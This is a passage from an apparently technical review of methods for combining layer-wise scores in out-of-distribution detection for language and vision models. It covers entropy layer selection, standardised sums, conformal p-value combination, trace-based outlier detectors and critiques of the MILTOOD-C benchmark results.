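For a histogram with four bins, the entropy ranges from 0, when all scores fall into one bin, to 1.39, when they spread evenly over the four. The researchers take low entropy as a sign that the ID scores are concentrated and therefore easier to separate from OOD scores. But the entropy does not depend on where the OOD scores fall, so a set of layers that gave every image the same score would have an entropy of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

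With ImageNet as ID and a mid-sized CLIP model, the method missed 30.7% of OOD images on average, compared with 42.3% for the last layer. With a larger CLIP model, the share barely changed, from 37.2% to 37.1%. Choosing layers at random did about as well on average as choosing them by entropy, but its results varied much more. Most of the average gain therefore seems to come from combining several layers, and the entropy rule seems mainly to avoid poor choices of layers.

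The result can also depend on the number of bins. For example, if the range from 0 to 1 is split into two bins, the scores 0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.45 all fall into one, so the entropy is 0. With four bins they occupy two, and the entropy is 0.69; with ten they occupy four, and it is 1.39. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* that the number of bins matters with small datasets. On brain scans, with fewer than 1,000 ID images, changing it shifted the AUROC by up to 19.3 percentage points. Their method computes the entropy with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins and chooses the set of layers with the lowest average entropy.

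They tested it on brain scans and tissue images with two medical versions of CLIP. For brain scans, BioMedCLIP's AUROC on the more similar OOD images rose from 0.500 with a single histogram to 0.973 with the new method. On tissue images, the same model reached 0.364 with the new method, which is worse than chance and below the 0.527 of the last layer alone. The rule ignores where the OOD scores fall, and more stable entropy estimates don't correct that.

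The evidence for X-Mahalanobis, MM++ and both entropy-based methods comes from images. A text detector could apply the entropy rule to distances computed on ID texts, but would first have to put the distances for all candidates on the same scale. Otherwise, a layer with numerically small distances would fill few bins and look better than it is.

Chen and colleagues' search gained little over averaging all 12 layers, so a selection rule may add little when hidden states are averaged. Selection might matter more in a decoder with dozens of layers and vectors of very different sizes, where a plain average is harder to justify.

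## Adding up one distance per layer

If $d_\ell(x)$ is the distance of text $x$ at layer $\ell$, the simplest form of score aggregation is a weighted sum:

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\, d_\ell(x).$$

Unlike an average of hidden states, a sum of per-layer distances doesn't require a coordinate to have the same meaning at every layer. The hard part is choosing the layer weights without examples of unfamiliar text.

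### Weights learned from anomalous examples

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) set the weights with logistic regression. Working with image classifiers, they computed the Mahalanobis distance at several layers for 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, then fitted the weights that best predicted which images were OOD. A layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero, and a layer whose distances are larger but no more informative gets a small weight.

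For one classifier trained on small photographs, with pictures of house numbers as OOD, the last layer's distance detected 54.5% of OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, while the weighted sum detected 91.5%. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* describes this work as showing no significant benefit from aggregation, which seems inconsistent with that result. The gain was much smaller, from 92.3% to 96.4%, when Lee and colleagues first altered each image slightly to reduce its distance. This step has no direct equivalent for text, because tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts.

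These tests favour the method, since the regression's OOD examples came from the same dataset as the OOD test images. Lee and colleagues therefore also fitted the regression with adversarial images, which are ID images altered slightly to fool the classifier, in place of the OOD examples. Over 18 combinations of classifier and OOD dataset, the average share of OOD images caught fell from 94.7% to 86.2%. Two thirds of the loss came from a single classifier, whose average fell from 91.2% to 56.3%. Fitting the weights to the wrong kind of anomaly can thus make detection much worse.

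### Putting the layers on the same scale

Without OOD examples, the obvious choice is to weight every layer equally. The squared Mahalanobis distances of the training texts average exactly 768 at every layer of a BERT-sized model, which seems to suit equal weights, but their spread can differ between layers. Their standard deviation would be about 39 if the vectors were Gaussian, and it is larger at a layer with more extreme vectors.

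Suppose two independent layers both have an ID mean score of 768, with standard deviations of 40 and 200. A test text scores 968 at the first layer and 768 at the second, so its average is 868, which is 100 above the mean. The average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40^2+200^2}/2 \approx 102$ over ID texts, so the text's average is only about one standard deviation above the mean, even though its first-layer score is five standard deviations above.

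Standardising each score before averaging, as GNOME does with the distances from its two models, solves this problem:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{d_\ell(x)-m_\ell}{\sigma_\ell},$$

where $m_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distance at layer $\ell$ over held-out ID texts. The test text now scores 5 and 0, with an average of 2.5. The average of two independent standardised scores has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the text is about 3.5 standard deviations above normal.

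Standardisation weights each layer's distance by $1/\sigma_\ell$, which gives useful and useless layers equal influence. A few very strange ID texts can inflate $\sigma_\ell$ and hide anomalies at that layer. The median and interquartile range are safer than the mean and standard deviation when the held-out texts may include such texts.

Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, but they can have the same problem. At a layer where all vectors point in nearly the same direction, the similarities may all fall between 0.98 and 1, so the layer hardly affects a raw average. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, still got good results on images by taking the raw similarity to the closest class mean at each layer and averaging these with equal weights. With a small image classifier, their average AUROC over five OOD datasets was 0.950, compared with 0.927 for a method that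 picks one layer for each image.

### Mean, median, minimum and maximum

The best way to combine standardised scores depends on how many layers an anomaly affects. Suppose a model has five layers whose standardised scores are independent and Gaussian for ordinary texts. The table gives the threshold at which each rule wrongly flags 5% of ordinary texts, and the combined scores of three unfamiliar texts:

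- Text A deviates strongly at one layer: 4.0, −0.5, 0.3, −0.8, 0.2.
- Text B deviates at two layers: −0.5, 0.2, 3.0, 2.8, −0.4.
- Text C deviates slightly at all of them: 1.2, 0.9, 1.4, 1.0, 1.3.

| Rule | Threshold | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.64 | 1.02 (flagged) | 1.16 (flagged) |
| Median | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 (flagged) |
| Minimum | −0.12 | −0.80 | −0.50 | 0.90 (flagged) |
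| Maximum | 2.32 | 4.00 (flagged) | 3.00 (flagged) | 1.40 |

The maximum catches texts that are very unusual at any layer, but its threshold has to rise as layers are added, from 1.64 for one layer to 2.63 for 12 independent ones. The minimum catches a text only if its score is fairly high at every layer, so one uninformative layer can make it miss the text. The median tolerates uninformative layers as long as they are a minority. The mean is a compromise, but a single strong deviation affects it less as the number of layers grows.

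*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation* uses the mean, median and minimum as simple baselines for text, without standardising the distances first. With class-wise distances, it combines the layers separately for each class and then takes the lowest result. Lee and colleagues instead find the nearest class at each layer and then combine the layers. Suppose a request's distance from the billing class is 1 at the first layer and 9 at the second, while its distance from the travel class is 9 at the first and 1 at the second. Taking the nearest class at each layer and then averaging gives 1, so the request looks ordinary. Averaging within each class first gives 5 for both, because neither class fits the request at both layers.

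A majority vote is closely related to the median. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) tests it on images, combining different kinds of score rather than layers. Each detector's threshold is set to give the same false alarm rate, and the vote flags an image if at least half of the detectors do. With an odd number of detectors, this is the same as ranking the image among ID images on each score and applying a threshold to the median rank.

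They also tried a joint score, which is the share of ID images that score no higher than the new image on every measure. It behaves more like the minimum, because an image that exceeds every ID image on one measure but is average on another gets at most 0.5. With two independent measures, the threshold for 5% false alarms is about 0.70, so the joint score misses that image.

### Mahalanobis distance features

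Xu and colleagues derived a weighted sum of distances for text from a geometric problem. Join a text's pooled vectors from all 12 layers into one vector $\Phi(x)$ of 9,216 dimensions, then find the smallest ellipsoid that contains most of the ID texts:

$$\min_{R,\,c,\,\Sigma,\,\xi}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\Phi(x_i)-c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\Phi(x_i)-c) \le R^2+\xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0 .$$

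Here $c$ is the centre, $\Sigma$ the shape and $R$ the size. The slack $\xi_i$ lets text $i$ lie outside at a penalty, and $\nu$ sets how large that penalty is. Solving this directly is impractical because $\Sigma$ has about 42 million separate entries. Xu and colleagues simplify the problem in three steps.

1. They assume that $\Sigma$ is block-diagonal, with one 768 × 768 block for each layer and zeros elsewhere. The squared distance then splits into a sum of 12 terms, one per layer.
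2. They replace the centre and shape at each layer with the mean and covariance of the ID texts, apart from an adjustable factor: $\Sigma_\ell = \hat\Sigma_\ell / w_\ell$.
3. The distance becomes $\sum_\ell w_\ell\, d_\ell(x)$, where $d_\ell$ is the label-free Mahalanobis distance at layer $\ell$. Only the 12 weights, the size and the slacks remain to be found.

The 12 distances are called "Mahalanobis distance features" (MDF), and a one-class SVM with a linear kernel sets their weights. Each layer still needs its own covariance matrix, with shrinkage if there are few training texts.

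The block-diagonal assumption ignores all correlations between layers. If we treat the two coordinates from the earlier example, which have a correlation of 0.9, as two one-dimensional layers, the full ellipsoid gives a squared distance of 4.2 for the text at (2, 2) and 20 for the text at (1, −1). Adding the separate squared distances gives 8 and 2, which reverses their order. A weighted sum can detect a text that is far from normal at some layer, but not one whose position is ordinary at every layer and unusual only in combination.

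The next table gives the AUROC for mean-pooled vectors, except in the first row, where Xu and colleagues picked both the best layer and the better of CLS and mean pooling.

| Input to the one-class SVM | BERT, SST | RoBERTa, SST | BERT, CLINC150 | RoBERTa, CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors from the best single layer | 0.927 | 0.898 | 0.646 | 0.599 |
| 12 Euclidean distances | 0.901 | 0.995 | 0.553 | 0.569 |
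| 12 Mahalanobis distances (MDF) | 0.933 | 0.998 | 0.767 | 0.786 |
| MDF after masked-word training | 0.936 | 0.999 | 0.778 | 0.801 |
| MDF after training against public text | 0.970 | 0.992 | 0.812 | 0.805 |
| MDF after both | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.821 | 0.844 |

MDF beats the best single layer even though Xu and colleagues chose that layer using the test results. On CLINC150, nearly all the benefit comes from rescaling by the covariance, since using 12 Euclidean distances instead does worse than the best single layer. MDF also ranked the request for help with simple algebra, which BERT's best single layer missed, in the most anomalous quarter. But it placed the out-of-scope question "what oil is best for chicken" in the most familiar quarter, probably because the training data contain many requests about cooking chicken.

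These results don't show that using all 12 layers helps, because the single-layer baseline gives the SVM raw vectors rather than one Mahalanobis distance. Barkley and colleagues' single-layer Mahalanobis distance on BERT did better on both datasets than MDF without further training. The experiments may differ in other details, but the choice of distance could explain most of MDF's advantage.

The last three rows add fine-tuning without class labels. Masked-word training continues BERT's original task of predicting hidden words, using only ID texts, and its gains are small. Training against public text teaches the model to distinguish ID texts from sentences in books and Wikipedia. This helped more for BERT, but slightly lowered RoBERTa's result on SST. The training seems to change the hidden states so that the distances are more informative. The new classifier itself is a poor detector, and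 on CLINC150 the confidence of RoBERTa's classifier had an AUROC of only 0.621.

### What ID texts can reveal about the layers

Xu and colleagues write that MDF can automatically decide which layers matter, but their objective gives little reason to expect this. As printed, the final problem minimises $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + R^2$ plus a penalty on the slacks, subject to $\sum_\ell w_\ell d_\ell(x_i) \le R^2 + \xi_i$. Setting all the weights, $R$ and the slacks to zero satisfies every constraint and makes the objective zero, so every text gets a score of zero.

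The standard one-class SVM avoids this by rewarding distance from the origin. It treats points near the origin as outliers, so its score has to be reversed when small distances mean familiar texts. Its weight vector is a weighted average of the training texts' feature vectors. Since Mahalanobis distances have the same average at every layer, the 12 weights should be fairly similar, and MDF would be close to a plain sum. With Euclidean distances, layers with larger distances would get larger weights, which is the opposite of what standardisation does.

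The limitation applies to any method fitted only to ID texts. Suppose that OOD texts raise the average layer scores by the vector $\delta$, and that the scores have the same covariance matrix $V$ for both kinds of text. The weights that separate the two best are then

$$w \propto V^{-1}\delta .$$

ID texts can be used to estimate $V$, which describes how much each layer's score varies and how much the layers overlap, but they contain no information about $\delta$.

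A wrong guess about $\delta$ can greatly reduce the separation between OOD and ID texts. Take two layers whose standardised scores have a correlation of 0.8. If OOD texts raise only the first score, by 3, the best weights are 1 and −0.8. The second score then cancels much of the ordinary variation in the first, giving a separation of 5 standard deviations, compared with only 1.6 for equal weights. But if OOD texts raise both scores by 3, equal weights give a separation of 3.2 standard deviations and the weights 1 and −0.8 give only 1. The ID texts are the same in both cases, so they can't show which weights to use.

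Lee and colleagues' regression estimates $\delta$ from OOD examples. An unsupervised method has to assume a $\delta$ instead, and an equal rise at every layer is a natural choice when nothing is known. Someone who expects mainly new classes from a familiar source could give more weight to the upper layers of a fine-tuned model, but that choice relies on knowledge of the application rather than on the ID texts.

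### Turning each layer's score into a p-value

Standardisation makes the spread of the scores equal, but their distributions can still have different shapes. Ranking goes further by replacing each score with its position among the scores of held-out ID texts. If $n$ held-out texts have scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ at a layer and the new text has score $S$, its conformal p-value, as defined in *Conformal link prediction for false discovery rate control* (2023), is

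$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n+1} .$$

If 9 of 999 held-out texts score at least as high as the new text, $p$ is 0.01. For a new text from the same source as the held-out ones, the probability that $p$ is 0.05 or less is at most 5%, whatever the shape of the score distribution. But $p$ depends only on rank, so every text that scores higher than all $n$ held-out texts gets the same value, $1/(n+1)$, however much higher it scores.

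Several rules combine the p-values $p_1, \dots, p_L$ from different layers. Fisher's method adds their logarithms, $T = -2\sum_\ell \ln p_\ell$, and compares $T$ with a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom. With $t$ for the product of the p-values, *CODiT* (2022) gives the combined p-value as

$$p_{\text{Fisher}} = t\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}\frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!} .$$

Bonferroni's method multiplies the smallest p-value by $L$. Simes's method sorts the p-values and takes the smallest value of $L\,p_{(i)}/i$, where $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest. A third method doubles the mean p-value. The following table applies these methods to two texts, each with p-values from three layers.

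| Rule | One strong deviation (0.001, 0.5, 0.6) | Three moderate ones (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Simes | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Bonferroni | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| Doubled mean | 0.73 | 0.10 |

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection in deep neural networks*, compared Fisher and Simes across the layers of image classifiers. At a false alarm rate of 5%, their best detector caught 96.4% of OOD images with Fisher and 95.3% with Simes. They take Fisher's higher rate as a sign that anomalies tend to spread through the network. The best late layer they tried caught only 64.7% on its own.

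### Dependence between layers

Fisher's formula assumes that the p-values are independent, but the layers of a transformer share most of their content. In the extreme case where 12 layers are exact copies, an ordinary text with a p-value of 0.2 at every layer would get a combined p-value of 0.03, although the 12 layers contain no more evidence than one. A threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary texts would then flag 22%.

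*Cross-conformal predictors* (2012) reports that Fisher's method is badly miscalibrated when it combines heavily dependent p-values. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves a similar failure for a different kind of dependence, which arises when several new data points share the same held-out set.

Haroush and colleagues keep Fisher's statistic but discard the chi-squared distribution. They compute $T$ for a separate set of held-out ID images and rank each new image's $T$ among those. This controls the false alarm rate however strongly the layers depend on one another. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so it has no effect on AUROC. Dependence can still weaken detection, because correlated layers make $T$ vary more among ordinary inputs. Haroush and colleagues suggest this is why their detector did worse on DenseNet, which passes each layer's output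 directly to many later layers.

Averaging requires no second held-out set. Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022), in *p-DkNN*, double the mean of the layers' p-values, which Vovk and Wang proved valid under any dependence between them. The resulting test is conservative. With 12 layers, the doubled mean is 0.05 or less only if the p-values add up to at most 0.3, so a single p-value above 0.3 prevents an alarm.

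In p-DkNN, however, a small p-value means the input should be accepted. The method uses t-tests instead of ranks to compare the input's distances to its nearest neighbours from different classes. The p-value is small when one class is clearly closer than another, and the model abstains when no class stands out. An input far from every class can still be clearly closest to one of them, so the full method also checks its distance from the chosen class separately.

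Dziedzic and colleagues found equal weights too cautious, so they tuned the weights for each dataset. For handwritten digits, they gave the last of four layers 94% of the weight, so the other three add little to the combined score. Their method also differs slightly from Vovk and Wang's weighted average, so the proof doesn't fully cover the tuned version.

### P-values on text

The closest test on text is *Polysemantic Dropout*, which combined p-values from three layers of each model. Its dropout score measures how many of a layer's most active neurons must be switched off before the model's answer changes. The paper tested EYE-LLaMA, which answers questions about eye care, and MentaLLaMA, which analyses posts about mental health. The OOD texts were questions about Covid-19 and multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

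| p-value used | EYE-LLaMA, Covid | EYE-LLaMA, exams | MentaLLaMA, Covid | MentaLLaMA, exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 alone | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Layer 15 alone | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Layer 22 alone | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Bonferroni | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

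The arithmetic mean did best, although it is the rule least sensitive to a single small p-value. The constant that multiplies the mean makes the rule conservative but doesn't affect its AUROC. When every text has all three p-values, the geometric mean ranks texts in the same order as Fisher's method, since both depend only on the product of the p-values. Bonferroni, which uses only the smallest p-value, did worse than layer 7 alone for EYE-LLaMA.

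Part of the gain may come from scoring questions that have no p-value at some layers, rather than from combining evidence. The researchers switched off at most 30 neurons, and many answers never changed. On EYE-LLaMA's own held-out questions, 91% of answers changed at layer 7 but only 56% at layer 22. A question has no p-value at a layer where its answer stays the same, so the combination averages the p-values from the remaining layers.

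In the single-layer results for layer 7 of EYE-LLaMA, the raw score had an AUROC of only 0.53 on the Covid questions, compared with 0.77 for its p-value. The two should be almost equal, because a rank-based p-value keeps the order of the scores, apart from ties. The treatment of unchanged answers might explain the difference, but until someone resolves it, the results are weak evidence for any particular rule. Repeating the comparison with Mahalanobis distances would avoid the missing values, because every text has a distance at every layer.

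## Detecting unusual patterns in the layer-by-layer scores

A weighted sum fixes the importance of each layer in advance, and ID texts can't be used to find which weights suit unfamiliar texts. The alternative is to keep the layer scores separate and check whether the whole list resembles the lists from ID texts. In *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues call this list the text's trace through the model and run standard outlier detectors on it. The method has six steps.

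1. Fit the chosen distance at every layer, separately for each class.
2. Score the new text against every class at every layer. With 12 layers and 77 classes, this gives a matrix of 924 distances.
3. Compute the same matrix for every training text. These matrices form the reference set.
4. For each class, take the new text's distances to that class at all layers. Use an outlier detector to compare them with the same distances for the training texts of that class.
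5. Keep the lowest of the class results, because an ordinary text should fit at least one class.
6. Flag the text if this result exceeds a threshold.

If $d_{\ell,c}(x)$ is the distance from text $x$ to class $c$ at layer $\ell$, and $A_c$ is the outlier detector fitted to class $c$, the score is

$$s(x) = \min_c A_c\big(d_{1,c}(x), \dots, d_{L,c}(x)\big).$$

Maximum cosine similarity ignores the classes, so it gives each text a single trace and needs only one outlier detector.

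Darrin and colleagues also tried fitting one detector to the whole matrix, which usually worked worse. Averaged over three kinds of distance, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for the isolation forest, a popular detector, and from 0.87 to 0.50 (chance level) for the local outlier factor, another detector.

### Isolation forest and local outlier factor

An isolation forest separates texts with random cuts. Each tree picks a layer at random, picks a random value between the lowest and highest reference scores at that layer, and splits the reference texts there. It then splits each part in the same way until every reference text is alone. Outliers end up alone after few cuts, so the detector scores each text by the average number of cuts over many trees. If five texts score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 at one layer, the first cut there has a 67% chance of isolating the text at 10 but only an 11% chance of isolating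 the text at 1.

The local outlier factor compares how tightly packed the texts are around a new text and around its neighbours. In the simplest version, with one neighbour, it is roughly the distance to the nearest reference text divided by that text's distance to its own nearest neighbour. Suppose the reference scores are 0, 1, 2, 100, 110 and 120. A new score of 5 gets a factor of 3, because it lies 3 away from a text whose own neighbour is only 1 away. A new score of 130 gets a factor of 1, although it lies farther from any reference score, because gaps of 10 are normal in that region. (The density formula printed in the paper omits an inverse, without which outliers would get low factors.)

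Darrin and colleagues also apply Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity and integrated rank-weighted (IRW) depth twice, first to the hidden states and then, as outlier detectors, to the resulting traces.

A trace can be unusual even if no single score in it is. In the next table, each of five ordinary texts has the same standardised score at all three layers, while a new text scores high, low and high. The last column gives the average number of cuts each text passes through in an isolation forest grown on the five ordinary texts.

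| Text | Layer scores | Mean | Local outlier factor | Average cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1, −1, −1 | −1.00 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.50 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary | 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| New | 1, −1, 1 | 0.33 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The new text's three scores and their mean are all within the ordinary range. Its local outlier factor is nearly twice the normal value because the layers' scores always agree in the ordinary texts. The isolation forest doesn't separate the new text from the two most extreme ordinary ones, because each cut uses only one layer. It is therefore better at finding extreme scores than odd combinations of moderate ones. A Mahalanobis distance between traces works well for such combinations because it gives a large weight to differences between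 layers whose scores normally agree.

### The MILTOOD-C benchmark

Darrin and colleagues built a benchmark, MILTOOD-C, because earlier tests mostly used English texts and classifiers with few classes. It has 27 datasets in English, French, German and Spanish, with 2 to 150 classes. The tasks include recognising sentiment, sorting bank customers' requests and predicting the outcomes of Swiss court cases. The researchers fine-tuned six encoders from the BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa families on the ID datasets.

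The appendix lists 176 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, 110 of them in English. Both datasets in a pair are in the same language, because every method easily detected a change of language. The OOD texts always come from a different dataset than the ID texts, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well methods detect new classes from a familiar source.

Two of the English pairs contain no unfamiliar text. TREC is a collection of questions with two sets of labels, six broad and 50 fine, and the benchmark treats the two versions as separate datasets. A sound detector should have an AUROC of about 0.5 when one version is ID and the other is OOD, so even if it were perfect on the other 174 pairs, its average would be 0.994.

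### Results on the benchmark

The table gives AUROC and FPR95, which here means the share of ordinary texts flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD texts. The columns show the score computed at each layer, and the rows show the method for combining the layers.

| Combination | Mahalanobis | Maximum cosine | IRW depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.92 / 0.25 | 0.92 / 0.22 | 0.66 / 0.79 |
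| Mean of the scores | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.93 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.47 |
| Median of the scores | 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.27 | 0.82 / 0.50 |
| Isolation forest | 0.94 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.12 | 0.89 / 0.34 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.87 / 0.39 | 0.93 / 0.20 | 0.82 / 0.54 |
| Mahalanobis on traces | 0.90 / 0.27 | 0.93 / 0.20 | 0.81 / 0.50 |
| Cosine on traces | 0.88 / 0.32 | 0.98 / 0.04 | 0.89 / 0.28 |
| IRW depth on traces | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.99 / 0.02 | 0.82 / 0.43 |

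With the Mahalanobis distance, the isolation forest raises the AUROC by only 0.02, and the other four outlier detectors do worse than the last layer alone. The isolation forest is the most dependable detector because its AUROC is higher than the last layer's for all three scores.

The best pairing is IRW depth with traces of cosine scores, but IRW depth's success doesn't carry over to other scores. On Mahalanobis traces, its AUROC is 0.81, well below the last layer's 0.92. Choosing an outlier detector because it did well with cosine similarity could therefore make a Mahalanobis detector worse.

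The small gain for Mahalanobis depends on the overall last-layer figure of 0.92. Averaging the paper's conflicting results for separate ID datasets gives larger gains in every language.

| Language | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| German | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.85 |

If these figures are right, the gain is 0.07 to 0.13, but part of it may come from a baseline weakened by using a separate covariance matrix for each class. With CLINC150 as the ID dataset, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance scored 0.77, and the isolation forest raised the score to 0.90. Chen and colleagues' last-layer detector, which used a shared matrix, had already scored 0.976 on that dataset's out-of-scope requests.

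Plain averaging does badly with Mahalanobis distances, but with cosine similarities it does slightly better than the last layer. This may be because the scores are not standardised, and Mahalanobis distances can vary much more in size between layers and classes than cosine similarities do.

The minimum over layers did even worse with Mahalanobis distances. Its AUROC on the English pairs was 0.50 with no variation, which suggests that every text had the same minimum. The traces may have included an extra row for the vectors that enter the first layer. In BERT-type models, the input CLS vector is identical for all texts, so its distance from the class means is always zero. Common software returns these input vectors along with the hidden states, so anyone who builds traces from CLS vectors should check that this row is left out.

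The outlier detectors add little computing time. For each text, the isolation forest took 1.1 milliseconds and the Mahalanobis distance between traces took 5.8.

### Comparison with the oracle layer

The isolation forest comes within 0.01 of the oracle layer's average AUROC for both the Mahalanobis distance (0.95) and IRW depth (0.90), without using any OOD texts. This is the most useful result for someone who doesn't know which layer to choose.

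Darrin and colleagues write that their methods can outperform the oracle, but only two of the 15 combinations do. Both use cosine similarity at each layer, for which the oracle reaches 0.97. One then uses cosine similarity on the traces, and the other uses IRW depth. A method can in principle beat the oracle because a trace contains information that no single layer has. In the three-layer example, the new text stands out only when the scores are considered together.

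The size of the improvement is surprising, however, because layer scores that separate the texts poorly on their own would have to separate them perfectly in combination. With French tweets as ID, cosine similarity had an average AUROC of 0.63 at the last layer and 0.67 when averaged over layers, while an isolation forest on the same layer scores had 1.00. Cosine similarity on cosine traces also averaged 1.00 in French, German and Spanish, with no variation between pairs.

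Some results in the appendix conflict with these. It averages the English experiments once by ID dataset and once by OOD dataset. For the isolation forest on cosine scores, the nine figures listed by ID dataset average 0.93, while the twelve listed by OOD dataset average 0.52. The two lists don't cover exactly the same datasets, but that can't explain such a large gap. The tables for the other three languages have the same problem, so at least one set of results must be wrong or mislabelled.

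The method was less consistent on images. On nine of ten OOD collections, the isolation forest raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.960 to 0.997. On the tenth, CIFAR-10, which closely resembles the training photographs, it lowered the AUROC from 0.960 to 0.804. These results are more mixed than Darrin and colleagues' conclusion that combining layers hardly helped their vision transformer. If text behaves similarly, traces would help with texts from new sources but could hurt with new classes from a familiar source, a case that MILTOOD-C hardly tests.

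### Using the training texts twice

The outlier detectors use the reference set to learn what an ordinary trace looks like. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* defines this set as the traces of all training texts, and computes those traces using means, covariances and neighbours from the same texts. The paper doesn't mention using held-out texts or excluding a text from the data it is compared with.

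With maximum cosine similarity, this procedure would fail if carried out literally. Every training text is its own nearest neighbour, so it would score −1 at every layer and all reference traces would be identical. A new text rarely has an exact match, so its scores would be above −1 whether it is familiar or not. For example, an ordinary request might score −0.98 at every layer and an unfamiliar one −0.90.

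The effect on detection would depend on the outlier detector:

- An isolation forest can't split identical traces, so every new text would get the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5.
- IRW depth would be zero for almost every new text, because all the reference traces lie on the same side of it in any direction. The AUROC would again be about 0.5.
- The local outlier factor would divide by zero. Software usually prevents this by adding a tiny constant, and the factor would then rank texts by their distance from the list of −1s, much like a simple sum.

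The reported AUROCs for the first two are 0.94 and 0.99, so the procedure as described can't have produced them. The code probably excluded each text from its own comparison or used other texts for the reference set. Overlap between the ID test texts and the training texts doesn't explain the high results either, because those test texts would also have scored −1 at the last layer, and its AUROC would have been almost perfect instead of 0.92. The near-perfect cosine results remain unexplained, and a rerun with separate reference texts would be needed before relying on them.

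Mahalanobis distances have a milder form of the problem, because new ordinary texts score higher than the texts used in the fit. In a class with 5,000 texts and 768 dimensions, they score about 18% higher at every layer, or roughly 3.5 standard deviations. An isolation forest makes all its cuts within the range of the reference scores, so it gives the same result to every text above this range at all layers, which would leave many familiar and unfamiliar texts tied.

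The safe procedure uses three separate groups of ID texts: one to fit the distances, one to build the reference traces and one to set the threshold. With little data, a single group can serve the first two purposes by rotation. The detector fits the distances on four fifths of the group, computes traces for the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every text has a trace from distances fitted without it.

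### Scores from changes between layers

The traces so far record where a text lies at each layer. Other detectors measure how the hidden state changes between layers, which can help because an unusual update can be hard to detect within a large hidden state. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 before a layer, and the layer's update to it has a standard deviation of 1. An update 5 above the average is five standard deviations from normal, but it moves the new hidden state by only about half a standard deviation.

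BLOOD, the method introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, measures how sensitive each layer's output is to small changes in its input. If $J_\ell$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of one layer's output with respect to the previous layer's output, the score is the sum of its squared entries:

$$b_\ell(x) = \lVert J_\ell(x) \rVert_F^2 .$$

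For example, if a layer turned the vector $(a, b)$ into $(2a, b)$, the score would be $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. BLOOD assumes that a trained model transforms familiar texts more smoothly than unfamiliar ones, so a high score suggests that a text is OOD. Computing the score requires no training texts, means or covariances, which is useful when the training data are unavailable. But it requires derivatives of the network, which take more computation than a distance.

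Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, combine changes between layers with a distance on traces. Their aim is to catch inputs that make a decoder misbehave, not unfamiliar text in general, but the same arithmetic could serve both purposes. They take the last token's hidden state $h_\ell$ at each layer and compute the change to the next layer. They then standardise each coordinate of the change and take the length of the result:

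$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert_2 .$$

The means $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviations $\sigma_\ell$ come from 200 ordinary texts. That is too few to estimate correlations between thousands of coordinates, so this version of the Mahalanobis distance ignores the correlations.

Next, Min and colleagues standardise the layer scores to get a list $z$ with one entry per layer, and compute a second Mahalanobis distance on this list:

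$$D = \sqrt{(z-\bar z)^\top P\,(z-\bar z)} .$$

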